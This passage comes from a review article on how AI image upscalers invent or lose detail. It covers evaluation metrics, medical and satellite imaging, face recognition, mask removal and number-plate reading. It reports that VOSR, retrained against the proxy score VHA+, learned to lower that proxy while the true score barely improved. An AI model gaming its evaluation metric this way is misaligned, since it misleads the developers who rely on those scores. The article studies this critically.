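where ℓ is the logarithm of the answer's probability, averaged over the pieces of text that make up the answer. Questions count as zero if the image they came from barely supports the answer. Suppose the original shows an 8 on a door, and the model gives the answer "8" a probability of 0.9 from the original and 0.1 from the output. The question then adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the sum behind F. A higher score means more lost, altered or invented content.

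Ryou and colleagues tested this on 540 outputs, made by six generative upscalers from 90 photographs. Two hundred people rated the outputs, and each output received about 20 ratings. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the average rating, compared with 0.54 when the same model used the instructions from *Hallucination Score*. With questions about the original alone, the correlation was 0.52, and with questions about the output alone, it was 0.47. VHA+, a small network trained to imitate the scores, reached 0.66 and takes 17 milliseconds per image instead of 101 seconds. Ryou and colleagues compared settings on the same 540 outputs, so these figures may be slightly too high, though most changes of setting made little difference.

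The two collections of human judgements give very different pictures of the older scores:

| Score | Agreement with people, fidelity dataset (2025) | Agreement with people, VHA dataset (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| SSIM | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| LPIPS | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| CLIP-IQA (no reference) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Best new measure | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The choice of images probably explains most of the gap. Rocafort and colleagues picked outputs that ranged evenly from close to the original to very different from it, and some of their inputs were so blurred that the adversarial upscalers produced only vague shapes. Almost any comparison with the original can detect differences that large. The 2026 study used photographs that had only been shrunk, all six of its upscalers were generative, and its raters were told to ignore sharpness and noise. LPIPS can therefore detect a complete failure,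 but it is nearly useless for ranking sharp pictures by how much of their content is false. No-reference scores did badly in both studies.

### How often upscalers change content

*Hallucination Score* provides the most direct figures. It used GPT-4o to judge four upscalers on 3,000 image crops that software had shrunk fourfold and degraded with realistic blur, noise and compression.

| Upscaler | Considerable or severe false content (score 1 or 2) | Minimal or none (score 4 or 5) |
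|---|---|---|
| Swin2SR (regression) | 19% | 48% |
| StableSR (diffusion) | 25% | 49% |
| SeeSR (diffusion) | 38% | 37% |
| PASD (diffusion) | 57% | 21% |

The three diffusion upscalers noticeably changed the content of between a quarter and more than half of the crops. In GPT-4o's explanations, the changes include a face that was not in the original, people and posters added to the side of a train, and a framed portrait of a dog that became a portrait of a person.

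The figure of 19 percent is surprisingly high for a regression upscaler. Regression can produce false detail, as the bright band on the strip showed, but the judge may also have counted some blur as false detail. The judge gave bicubic interpolation an average of 4.67 on the same crops, although interpolation invents no objects and should have scored 5. StableSR, a generative upscaler, averaged 3.36 and Swin2SR, a regression one, averaged 3.38, so generative upscalers do not necessarily do much worse on this measure.

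Some images are difficult for every upscaler. The three diffusion upscalers' scores correlated with each other at 0.34 on average, and the regression upscaler's scores correlated with theirs almost as strongly. This would be expected if part of the difficulty comes from how little information the small image contains.

Which upscaler is most faithful depends on the test. Rocafort and colleagues also found that StableSR preserved content better than SeeSR, and they blame the text descriptions SeeSR derives from the blurred input. But on one set of real photographs, StableSR had the worst VHA score of six generative upscalers, at 1.44 against 1.34 for SeeSR, though it was among the better ones on another set. The 2026 model VOSR had the best (lowest) score on both sets, at 1.02 and 0.75, so newer upscalers may be improving. However, VHA measures the average amount of change, so it doesn't show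 how often VOSR still alters something important.

### Training against the scores

If a score can detect false detail, developers can train an upscaler to improve it. GPT-4o is too slow and expensive to consult at every training step, so *Hallucination Score* used a substitute. It rewarded outputs for resembling the original in the internal responses of DINO or CLIP, two networks that represent what an image shows. In most versions it also rewarded a good MUSIQ rating, to prevent the upscaler from retreating into blur. The results for SeeSR show what happens with different rewards:

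| Reward used to retrain SeeSR | GPT-4o's score (5 is best) | PSNR | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original version) | 2.99 | 23.7 | 68.7 |
| DINO, final layer | 4.25 | 24.7 | 31.7 |
| DINO, middle layers | 3.91 | 23.5 | 62.5 |
| DINO, middle layers, and MUSIQ | 3.85 | 23.0 | 70.3 |
| Pixel error and MUSIQ | 1.61 | 25.6 | 75.0 |

The second row has the least false content, but its MUSIQ rating is less than half the original's. The upscaler achieved much of the gain by leaving detail out. The fourth row is a better compromise, with a large improvement and no loss of apparent quality, though its PSNR is 0.7 decibels lower. On one set of real photographs, similar training raised PASD's GPT-4o score from 2.72 to 3.87 but lowered its PSNR by 3 decibels, which doubles the squared error.

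The version in the last row clearly beat the original SeeSR on both PSNR and MUSIQ, two of the usual scores, so a developer who looked only at those would have chosen it. But GPT-4o found far more false content in it than in any other version.

Retraining VOSR with VHA+ and MUSIQ seemed to have no drawbacks. On two sets of real photographs, PSNR rose by 0.5 and 0.4 decibels, the MUSIQ rating rose slightly, and the VHA+ score, where lower is better, fell by 31 and 34 percent. But the score from VHA, the slower method that VHA+ imitates, fell by only 7 and 5 percent. VOSR had learned to lower its VHA+ score in particular, and most of the apparent improvement disappeared when VHA was used instead.

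Rocafort and colleagues checked their result with networks other than the one they had trained against, and their gains were small too. The predicted change in content for SeeSR, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, fell from 0.43–0.48 to 0.41–0.46, depending on the network. PSNR rose by 0.3 decibels. They did not report a no-reference score, so it is unclear how much sharpness was lost, if any. The retrained program restored the bride, but in another picture it turned a flag into a lamp.

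All of these gains are in automatic scores. The people in the studies rated only upscalers without the extra training. *Hallucination Score* also acknowledges that, although such training reduces false details that look wrong, "plausible ones may still show up in the final outputs". The upscaler therefore makes fewer of the errors that would warn someone who wants to use the picture as evidence.

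### Medical scans

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration looked for small false details in upscaled CT images. They trained an SRGAN-type adversarial upscaler on scans of six patients and tested it on a seventh. In one output, a single loop of bowel had become two. In another, some fatty tissue appeared as dark as air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where it doesn't belong, so this error could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

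Their method, sFRC, compares small patches so that the rest of the image cannot hide an error. It splits each patch into waves, from coarse to fine, and calculates how well the output and the original agree at each frequency q:

FRC(q) = Σ f₁ · f₂* / √(Σ|f₁|² · Σ|f₂|²)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the waves of that frequency in the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over all directions. The result is near 1 for coarse waves that match and falls towards 0 as the waves get finer. For CT, sFRC flags a patch if the result drops below 0.5 at a frequency lower than about 32 percent of the highest the scan can hold. Fourfold shrinking keeps roughly the lowest 25 percent of frequencies, so to pass, a patch must match the original at somewhat higher frequencies than the small image contained.

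To set this threshold, the researchers consulted a medical officer and marked three kinds of false feature in five of the upscaler's own outputs: plaque-like spots, indentations and unnatural distortions. The five images came from the same patient as the test, so the threshold may suit other patients less well. On 188 images, each divided into 64 patches, the results were:

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | Patches flagged |
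|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 33.9 | 0.904 | 36.8% |
| SRGAN | 36.7 | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| SR-WGAN, a more advanced adversarial upscaler | 39.9 | 0.970 | 4.2% |

The more advanced upscaler had about half the squared error of the older one but slightly more flagged patches. Kc and colleagues caution that some of the extra flags may be false alarms. On scans with sharper processing than the training scans, the rates of flagged patches rose to 6.5 and 7.5 percent.

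Interpolation invents no anatomy, but it has by far the highest rate because sFRC also flags missing detail, which Kc and colleagues count as a kind of hallucination. The percentages therefore measure how often a patch is unfaithful, whether the upscaler adds detail or loses it. By this measure, both adversarial upscalers were much more faithful than interpolation.

The same method shows how much a learned prior can make up for missing measurements. On four MRI scans, divided into 196 patches, a standard reconstruction without a learned prior had 2 flagged patches with all the data, 22 with half and 60 with a third. A neural network that also had only a third of the data had 43 flagged patches. This was an improvement, but a much smaller one than measuring half the data instead of a third.

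Hospitals use neural networks to shorten MRI scans. This is similar to upscaling, except that the network fills in skipped frequencies instead of pixels. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man with hip pain who had both a conventional scan and a faster one reconstructed by a Siemens product called Deep Resolve Boost. The conventional scan, which took about three minutes, showed an intact joint, but the two-minute scan showed cartilage coming loose from the head of the thigh bone. This false defect ran through at least 11 consecutive images, so looking at neighbouring images would not have exposed it.

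This case shows an error in the faster scan only if the conventional scan was right. The faster scan had a finer pixel grid, and Bosbach and colleagues report no surgery that could have confirmed which scan was correct. One patient also can't show how common such errors are. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* reports that raters comparing conventional and deep-learning scans had no significant preference for either when judging artifacts. Vertical bands appeared specifically in the deep-learning scans, but the study found no clear case of the faster method hiding a disease.

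True upscaling has also done well in at least one clinical test. *Deep Learning Superresolution for 7T Knee MR Imaging* (2026) reports much better-looking knee scans and no obvious false structures. Neither the upscaled images nor real high-resolution images of the same knees changed how doctors interpreted the scans. These diagnoses did not depend on the extra detail, so the test provides little evidence about how well the upscaler handles details that matter to a diagnosis.

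Few studies could have detected a problem of that kind. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that reported both an image score and an assessment by human readers on the same data. About 11 percent of the studies of generative methods, which the reviewers associate with hallucination more than most other methods, included human readers. These counts are minimums because they come mainly from titles and abstracts. None of the 263 studies evaluated a model observer, a program that attempts a set diagnostic task on the finished images, such as finding a particular lesion. Yu (2026) proposes one for fast MRI in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*.

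### Satellite images

Missing detail is easier to separate from invented detail in satellite images, because another satellite or an aircraft can photograph the same ground more sharply. The OpenSR-test benchmark pairs Sentinel-2 images with carefully aligned sharper ones. *DiffFuSR* (2025) explains that the benchmark reports three quantities: improvements are true details the upscaler added, omissions are true details it failed to add, and hallucinations are details absent from the sharper image. If the true strip is 1001, an output of 1001 would count as an improvement, flat grey as an omission and 0110 as a hallucination.

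*Beyond Pretty Pictures* (2025) used the benchmark's scores to compare the outputs of several upscalers with images from a sharper satellite. Plain interpolation had the lowest hallucination score. Among the trained upscalers, HighResNet, which merges several images of the same place, had the lowest score, and Swin2SR, which uses only one image, had the highest. This fits the theory, since an upscaler with more measurements has less to fill in from its prior.

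The comparison also tested whether the outputs were useful for making maps, by having a program label what each part of the image showed. The omission score ranked the upscalers in nearly the same order as the mapping results did. PSNR and the hallucination score predicted the mapping results poorly, probably because both favour blurry images. A low hallucination score therefore doesn't show by itself that an upscaler works well, since an upscaler can get one by adding no detail.

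### Limits of the design

All these experiments need a high-resolution original, which someone with a single frame from a security camera doesn't have. The satellite test by Iagaru and colleagues avoids part of this problem by checking whether other realistic details would fit the same measurement.

Test images made by shrinking are also easier to upscale than real ones, because the upscaler has often learned to reverse the same program that shrank them. *Multitemporal and multispectral data fusion for super-resolution of Sentinel-2 images* (2023) warns that performance on simulated and real images may differ substantially. Pairs of real low- and high-resolution images are harder to compare fairly, because the two are usually taken under different conditions. If a lorry appears in the low-resolution image but drives away before the high-resolution one is taken, an upscaler that correctly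 shows the lorry will seem to have invented it.

Heavier artificial damage may narrow the gap between test images and real photographs. GPT-4o gave SeeSR an average of 2.99 on the artificially damaged crops, and 2.92 and 3.11 on two sets of small photographs from real cameras. But these were ordinary photographs, and results on footage from a dirty security camera at night could still be much worse.

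The judges are another source of error. Rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.66 are good enough to compare upscalers over hundreds of images, but many individual pictures still get the wrong score. Under its instructions, GPT-4o also gives one score to the whole image, and a 4 allows small discrepancies that a viewer would notice only by looking carefully. A street scene could earn a 4 even if one digit on a parked car's number plate was wrong.

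## Experiments on identifying people and objects

People who enlarge a picture for an investigation usually want to answer one question, such as who someone is or what is on a number plate. An upscaler helps if it leads to more correct answers. Invented skin pores do no harm if the person is still identified correctly, but even a face that matches the original almost pixel for pixel can look like someone else.

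### People looking at small faces

Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022), in *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, asked 135 volunteers to name 30 celebrities from enlarged low-resolution pictures. The researchers shrank 14 faces to 20 by 20 pixels and 16 to 32 by 32. They then enlarged each face eightfold in two ways, with bicubic interpolation and with an AI upscaler (SRFlow for the smaller faces, GLEAN for the larger ones). Each volunteer saw every celebrity once, half AI-upscaled and half interpolated, with no time limit. Nine volunteers gave mostly blank or joking answers, so the analysis covers the other 126.

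The upscaled faces looked much better, but volunteers named them correctly no more often than the interpolated ones. On average, the share of correct names fell by 0.009, or about one percentage point. Results for individual faces ranged from 25 points worse for Hillary Clinton to 32 points better for Bruce Willis. Since 96 people saw one version of each face and only 30 saw the other, chance can easily move the result for a single face by ten points, but it moves the average over all 30 faces by only about two. The experiment is good evidence that these two upscalers brought no large average benefit, but weaker evidence about which faces they helped.

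Some of the pictures suggest why sharpness didn't help. SRFlow made Clinton look younger. GLEAN's picture of Tommy Lee Jones looked good, but the eyes and mouth had changed shape, and volunteers' recognition rate for him was 14 points lower. Velan and colleagues suspect that upscalers make faces more typical and so remove the peculiarities people use to recognise each other. A learned prior would make faces more typical in this way.

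Three of the four authors worked for Amped Software, which sells image-analysis software to forensic laboratories. The task also differs from most police work because the volunteers already knew these faces. They could fill in a blurred picture from memory, which may have left little room for upscaling to help. An officer who compares a stranger's face with a photograph has no such memory to use. Both upscalers also predate today's diffusion models.

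A newer experiment tested people on strangers' faces, though without AI upscaling. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people 320 pairs of police photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same man. One photograph in each pair was sharp. The researchers had shrunk the other until the pupils were 5 to 30 pixels apart, then enlarged it by bicubic interpolation. They chose difficult pairs, either two men who looked alike or two photographs of the same man in which he looked different.

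| Distance between the pupils | People: correct | People: certainty | ArcFace: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 66% | 79% | 97% |
| 20 pixels | 64% | 79% | 98% |
| 15 pixels | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 pixels | 51% | 77% | 95% |
| 5 pixels | 36% | 71% | 27% |

Certainty is an average in which a plain "yes" or "no" counts fully and "probably" counts half. It hardly fell while accuracy dropped to chance, so people did not notice how little they could see. The 36 percent in the last row is below chance, probably in part because "unsure" was never a correct answer.

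The last column matters more for upscaling because it shows that the 10-pixel pictures contained enough information to tell these men apart, even though people failed to use it. At that size, where people were guessing, ArcFace, the face-recognition network that scored the personalised restorations in *PFStorer*, still judged about 95 percent of the pairs correctly. In principle, a program could use that information to redraw the faces so that people could tell them apart too. ArcFace also failed at 5 pixels, and it is unknown whether those pictures still contained any information about identity.

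*Enhancing CCTV* reports three experiments in which researchers averaged several pixelated photographs of the same person. The averages were substantially easier to identify than single photographs for 88 human observers, a smartphone application and a commercial face-recognition system. This gain doesn't depend on a learned prior, because each extra photograph is another measurement of the same face.

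### Face-recognition software

Software offers a cleaner test because its only exposure to celebrities is through its training, and it can process millions of comparisons. In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, Norman and Farid (2025) built police-style lineups from 491,414 web photographs of 10,575 people. For each source photograph, they assembled a lineup of the five most similar faces of other people they could find and one other photograph of the same person. A recognition network passed if it ranked the photograph of the same person first.

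Norman and Farid then processed the lineup photographs but not the source photograph. They used CFR-GAN and NextFace, which redraw a turned head so that it faces the camera, and CodeFormer, a face restorer that sharpens the result.

| Treatment of all lineup photographs | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |
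| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |

Every treatment made both networks less accurate. Much of the damage probably comes from turning the heads, which requires inventing the hidden side of a face, but Norman and Farid do not report results for CodeFormer alone. Adding CodeFormer after CFR-GAN raised FaceNet's accuracy by ten points and lowered ArcFace's by nearly three, so a restoration that helps one network may harm another. Many of the photographs were also already reasonably clear, so restoration could do little except alter them.

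Norman and Farid argue that selective treatment works better. They trained a program to predict which lineups would fail, and report that ArcFace's accuracy rose to 92.8 percent when only those lineups were treated. But this figure matches what would result from treating every lineup that ArcFace failed and no others, and the program finds only about half of the failures. ArcFace fails 10.5 percent of lineups without treatment, so its accuracy starts at 89.5 percent. Treatment repaired 31.9 percent of the 30,535 failed lineups, which adds about 3.3 points and brings accuracy to 92.8 percent.

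The test of the prediction program itself showed a much smaller gain. Among about 49,000 lineups, the program correctly predicted 3,178 failures, and treatment turned 221 of these into successes. The program also flagged 292 lineups that ArcFace had got right, and treatment turned 31 of these into failures. The net gain was 190 lineups, or 0.4 percentage points.

Knowing which answers are wrong can greatly improve accuracy, even without restoring the images. ArcFace ranked the right person first or second in 94.7 percent of lineups, so taking the second-ranked face whenever the first was wrong would give 94.7 percent accuracy.

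Another of the paper's figures is probably wrong in the other direction. Norman and Farid write that 60 percent of correctly solved lineups fail after treatment. If so, treating everything would leave ArcFace with an accuracy of about 39 percent, not the 77.8 percent in their results. The 77.8 percent implies that treatment makes about 17 percent of the correct lineups fail, which is still more lineups than it fixes.

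Results on surveillance video are similarly modest. In *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues tried several ways to improve recognition, including CodeFormer. CodeFormer did not produce the gain they expected, but weighting pictures by their quality did help.

However, upscaling can bring large gains when the faces are very small. *Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models for Enhanced Face Super-Resolution* (2024) tested AdaFace, a recognition network designed for pictures of varying quality, on low-resolution celebrity faces. Without upscaling, AdaFace ranked the right person first in 27.0 percent of searches. SR3, the diffusion upscaler described earlier, raised that to 45.6 percent. The paper's own upscaler, which also feeds a list of facial features into the generator, raised it to 52.8 percent.

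The same test measured how often two pictures of one person score higher than two pictures of different people. SR3 raised that from 88.5 to 93.6 percent, so these gains don't come from scoring every pair as more alike. The successor paper, *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026), adds that the outputs with the best pixel accuracy are often not the ones that software recognises best. It cites an earlier experiment that compared several possible enlargements of the same face, and the one with the highest PSNR and SSIM was not the best for recognition.

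### A rise from 29 to 84 percent

In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) report the most striking result in favour of enhancement. They damaged photographs in seven ways, repaired them with the diffusion model Flux.1 Kontext, and compared each repaired face with another photograph of the same person. The repairs raised the accuracy of ArcFace, a face recognition model, from 29.1 to 84.5 percent. Dubai Police funded the work and employed three of the five authors.

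Ugail and colleagues describe a test with 3,000 people and 24,000 recognition attempts, which would be 3,000 for each type of damage and 3,000 for the undamaged photographs. Yet every percentage they report by type of damage is a multiple of 1/21. The table shows each percentage with the number of successes it would represent if there were only 21 faces of each type.

| Damage | Recognised before repair | Recognised after repair |
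|---|---|---|
| Shrinking and re-enlarging | 0.0% (0) | 71.4% (15) |
| Repeated JPEG compression | 4.8% (1) | 52.4% (11) |
| Gaussian blur | 4.8% (1) | 90.5% (19) |
| Motion blur | 9.5% (2) | 85.7% (18) |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 9.5% (2) | 81.0% (17) |
| Photographing a screen | 33.3% (7) | 95.2% (20) |
| Shifted colours | 85.7% (18) | 100.0% (21) |
| None | 100.0% (21) | 100.0% (21) |

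All of the percentages are multiples of one twenty-first, which would be extremely unlikely with 3,000 faces of each type. At least the detailed results seem to come from 21 faces, or 168 attempts in total. If so, the margin of error for the overall gain would be about five times as wide as the published one, and the true rate for shrunken faces, reported as 71.4 percent, could be anywhere from 50 to 86 percent.

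The "before" column averages 31.0 percent, not the reported 29.1. The averages before and after repair both include the undamaged photographs, which makes the gain look smaller. Without them, accuracy rises from 21.1 to 82.3 percent, and a gain of 61 points is too large to be chance even with 21 faces.

It is harder to accept that none of the shrunken faces matched before repair, because they had been reduced only three- to sixfold. In the experiment by Merino and colleagues, ArcFace still judged about 95 percent of pairs correctly after a tenfold reduction, though the original photographs were larger. A stricter threshold may explain the difference. Ugail and colleagues counted a match only above 75 percent similarity, while Merino and colleagues used a threshold of 0.356 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the two scales are the same, some of the faces that failed before repair would have matched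 under the lower threshold.

The results also don't include a separate figure for how often a repaired face matches a stranger. The reported accuracy equals the recall, the share of true matches that the program finds, as one would expect if everyone in the test had a matching photograph. But the person in a security video may not be in the police database. A repair program that pulled every blurred face towards a few typical ones could increase both true and false matches.

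The photographs come from Labelled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of news pictures, many of public figures. Flux's training data may include other pictures of the same people, but it is unlikely to include pictures of an unknown suspect.

### How a cleaner picture can help without new information

The gains for small faces are consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what an ideal observer could learn from the picture. Neither people nor ArcFace are ideal observers, so processing can still help them.

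The four-pixel strip shows the difference. Suppose a program has learned to name sharp strips and picks one of the six patterns at random whenever it sees grey. Given enlargements that contain grey, it is right one time in six. Now suppose an upscaler first turns (1, 0) into 1100, (0, 1) into 0011 and (1/2, 1/2) into 0110. The program then correctly names all the unambiguous strips, which make up a third of the total, and a quarter of the rest. Overall, it is right half the time, three times as often as before.

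A program that accounted for how the camera works and used its two readings directly would also be right half the time. The upscaler made up for a weakness in the first program, and no upscaler could raise that program's accuracy above this level.

ArcFace is in a similar position if it was trained mostly on clear faces. Turgeman and Tirer call this kind of benefit trivially expected, because the processing makes new images more like the training images. They therefore study a harder case, where the classifier is trained on images exactly as noisy as those it will later classify.

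In their model, an image is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The average image is μ in one class and −μ in the other, and every number also has random noise with variance σ². The separation between the classes is S = ‖μ‖²/σ². The classifier estimates both averages from N training images per class and assigns a new image to the closer one. For large d, its error rate is approximately

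Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²)) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds t.

The processing step reduces each image from d numbers to k, discarding only directions in which the two classes do not differ. A program can learn these directions from unlabeled images. The formula stays the same, with k in place of d. Because k is smaller than d, the fraction inside Q is larger. This gives the theorem that processing lowers the error rate for every finite number of training images. With unlimited training images, the error rates with and without processing both reach Q(√S), the error rate of an ideal classifier, so processing no longer helps.

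For images of 2,000 numbers reduced to 1,000, with S = 2.25, the formula gives:

| Training images per class | Error without processing | Error with processing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The estimated averages contain a random error in every direction, and these errors add up. A few examples are not enough to identify the useless directions, so a step that removes them helps the classifier.

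Turgeman and Tirer found the same pattern with real neural networks. They added noise to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. They then trained one classifier on the noisy pictures and another on the same pictures cleaned by a denoising program. With 5,000 training pictures, denoising cut the error rate from 60.4 to 49.8 percent. With 35,000, the error rate fell only from 35.8 to 33.8 percent. The denoiser had learned from 15,000 other photographs and had no extra information about the pictures in the test.

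Another experiment shows that the benefit doesn't depend on the picture looking better. On a harder collection with 100 classes, Turgeman and Tirer replaced each noisy picture with a list of 256 numbers from a network that had learned to summarise such pictures. A person can't see anything in these lists, but with 5,000 training pictures, using them cut the error rate from 80.0 to 48.7 percent. Someone who only wants software to give the right answer may not need a sharp picture.

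An investigator can also make two photographs of a face comparable without inventing detail, by blurring the good one to match the bad one. *Degrade or Super-Resolve to Recognize?* compared this approach with upscaling on surveillance and drone pictures. Degrading the reference photographs was more suitable for poor-quality faces. Upscaling was useful mainly when the pictures were relatively good, and then the best results came from combining it with degradation.

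### Faces behind masks

Removing a face mask from a photograph with AI is an extreme case, because the camera recorded almost nothing about the hidden part of the face beyond the shape of the cloth. Internet users tried this in 2026 to identify a masked federal agent and named the wrong man. Cooper and Farid (2026) then tested how closely such reconstructed faces match the real ones.

They first removed the lower half of 400 faces and asked three commercial systems to complete them. They then used ArcFace to compare each result with the original. ArcFace's similarity score averaged 0.71 for two ordinary photographs of the same person and 0.04 for photographs of two different people of the same gender and race. The completed faces averaged 0.34 with ChatGPT, 0.52 with Gemini and 0.51 with Grok, which completed only 80 of the faces. These scores are inflated because the upper half of each result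 came from the original photograph.

The second test used news photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks. ChatGPT and Gemini removed the masks, and ArcFace compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The average score was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.37 for Gemini, about halfway between the scores for a stranger and for the same person.

Whether such a score counts as a match depends on the threshold. A low threshold accepts many strangers, and a high one rejects more true matches. Cooper and Farid set thresholds for several rates of false matches:

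| False matches between strangers | Unmasked senators who fail to match their own portrait |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% |

Two ordinary photographs of the same person fail to match in less than 0.01 percent of cases at any of these thresholds. In a search of a million faces, the first row's rate of 1 in 100 produces about 10,000 false matches, so an investigator needs a threshold closer to the last row, where more than half of the right people are missed. The thresholds come from a bell curve fitted to the scores for pairs of different people, so the strictest ones are extrapolations.

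Cooper and Farid also asked ChatGPT 100 times to remove the mask from the same photograph of one senator. The outputs' similarity scores against the senator's portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. By their figures, a threshold for one false match in a million would be roughly 0.42, which is also the average of these scores. About half of the outputs would have matched the senator at that threshold. Gemini's scores for one senator varied less, from 0.21 to 0.36, and none of its outputs would have matched.

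The scores are well above those for strangers because the eyes and forehead are real. Cooper and Farid do not report scores for the masked photographs without AI reconstruction, so it is unclear whether the invented mouth and chin improve the match or worsen it. The senators are also public figures, and photographs of them may have been in the systems' training data. A reconstruction of an unknown person in a mask would probably match less well.

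### Number plates

Number plates are a much better subject. A plate has a known layout, a standard typeface and only a few dozen possible characters. Seven characters with 36 possibilities each allow about 78 billion plates, so identifying one takes about 36 bits of information. A greyscale image of 20 by 10 pixels stores 200 values of 8 bits each, or 1,600 bits. Blur, noise and compression destroy much of the information about the plate, but enough may remain to leave only one plate that fits. The characters would then be recovered detail, even if nobody could read them by eye.

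Agarwal, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Deciphering Severely Degraded License Plates*, studied pictures about 20 pixels wide, which they describe as frustratingly common in forensic work. They write that even advanced denoising and super-resolution could not extract useful information from them. A neural network trained to read plates could extract it, going directly from the small picture to the characters without producing a sharp image.

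In *Forensic Reconstruction of Severely Degraded License Plates*, Lorch, Agarwal and Farid (2019) extended this to plates 10 to 60 pixels wide, with noise up to twice as strong as the signal. Their network read these plates better than people did. *Learning to Decipher License Plates* continues this work on severely degraded images that people cannot read.

Such a network has a practical advantage over an upscaler because it can give a probability for each possible character. If a blurred shape fits both an 8 and a B, the network can assign 50 percent to one and 40 percent to the other. In Bahat and Michaeli's example, ESRGAN drew something like a 0 in place of a 1, with no indication that the character was uncertain.

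Running an upscaler before an ordinary reading program helps much less. *LPLC* (2025), a collection of plate photographs graded by legibility, includes a test of this with several adversarial upscalers. The best, Real-ESRGAN, improved the reading of 647 out of 11,027 plates, or 6 percent, and in many cases upscaling made the reading worse. Some plates must have been easy to read from the start, which limited the possible gain but doesn't explain the losses. A general-purpose upscaler may turn a blurred character into a sharp version of a different one.

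Recent competitions have tested specialised systems on real footage. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (2026) reports results on 3,000 test tracks, each a short series of images of one plate. The organisers supplied another 20,000 tracks for training, each with five poor and five good images of the plate. The winning team read 82.13 percent of the plates correctly, and three other teams also passed 80 percent. The winning result is impressive for images of this quality, but nearly one plate in five still had at least one error. If a plate has seven characters and errors are independent, the team read about 97 percent of individual characters correctly.

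A system can avoid some of these errors by giving no answer when an error is likely. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan, 2026) describes an entry to another competition, which gives two points for each correct character, deducts one for each wrong character and gives nothing for a blank. The system selects the five sharpest of ten frames, combines frames into a sixth picture, enlarges all six fourfold with an upscaler and passes them to two reading programs. The programs then vote on each character, with more weight for the more confident readings.

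If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third, so the system leaves a character blank if its confidence is below 0.33. This rule is right for the competition but much too lenient for an investigation. If a wrong character does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent.

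The probabilities are reliable only if the network has learned that kind of plate. Amped Software's *Introducing DeepPlate, Amped's Investigative Tool for AI-Powered License Plate Reading* (2024) announced a commercial service for severely degraded plates. The service covered eight countries at launch and is "for investigative purposes only". Selecting the wrong country gives the program a false constraint, so it may find one plate that fits the picture well but has its characters in an order that the real plate could not have had.

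## Documented cases from policing, news and phones

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the pictures and kept the originals. News reports describe people who enhanced a picture for a practical purpose, often without knowing that the program could invent detail. A well-documented case proves that a particular failure can happen and shows how people respond to it, but not how often it happens, since correctly enhanced pictures rarely make the news.

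Reporters use "AI-enhanced" for different operations. Upscaling and sharpening start from a poor recording of the subject, such as a blurred face. Mask removal is inpainting, in which a program fills in an area where the camera recorded only the mask. In general editing, the user asks for a change to the scene, such as an added badge. Chatbots with image generators can do all of these, but they may redraw the whole picture whichever one the user requests. The result is not guaranteed to match the original photograph when shrunk to the same size.

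### A stolen bass in Auckland

In May 2026 Auckland police learned that a bass guitar on the auction website Trade Me had the same serial number as one stolen more than three years earlier. They traced it to the thief and returned it to a music shop in the suburb of Takapuna. On 16 September the police Facebook page for North Shore, Rodney and West Auckland showed an officer and three shop workers holding the guitar. The post described it as a Fender worth $4,299.

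Readers who knew guitars saw the logo of the cheaper Squier brand and did not believe the price. One commented, "That's a Squire only worth $600," which is about a seventh of the figure in the post. The shop's manager told RNZ that the instrument was in fact a Fender Jazz American Bass. He had asked what happened to the picture and learned that police had used AI to improve it because the bass looked "too blurry" in the original shot.

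Police deleted the post after RNZ sent them questions. In a statement, they called the photograph "genuine" but confirmed the use of AI, which they said "goes against police processes and should not have happened". These details come from News Wire, which discloses that AI wrote its article and credits RNZ with breaking the story. The Otago Daily Times carried RNZ's report as *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook* (2026).

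Police have not named the tool. RNZ asked them for the unaltered photograph and details of how much had changed, but News Wire reported no answer. Without the original, outsiders can't tell which of two errors occurred. "Fender" and "Squier" both have six letters and end in "er", so if the word was small and blurred enough, it could have matched either name. In that case the program relied on its prior, which might favour Squier if cheap guitars appear in more photographs than expensive ones. If the original still showed enough of the word to rule out Squier, the program overrode detail that the camera had recorded.

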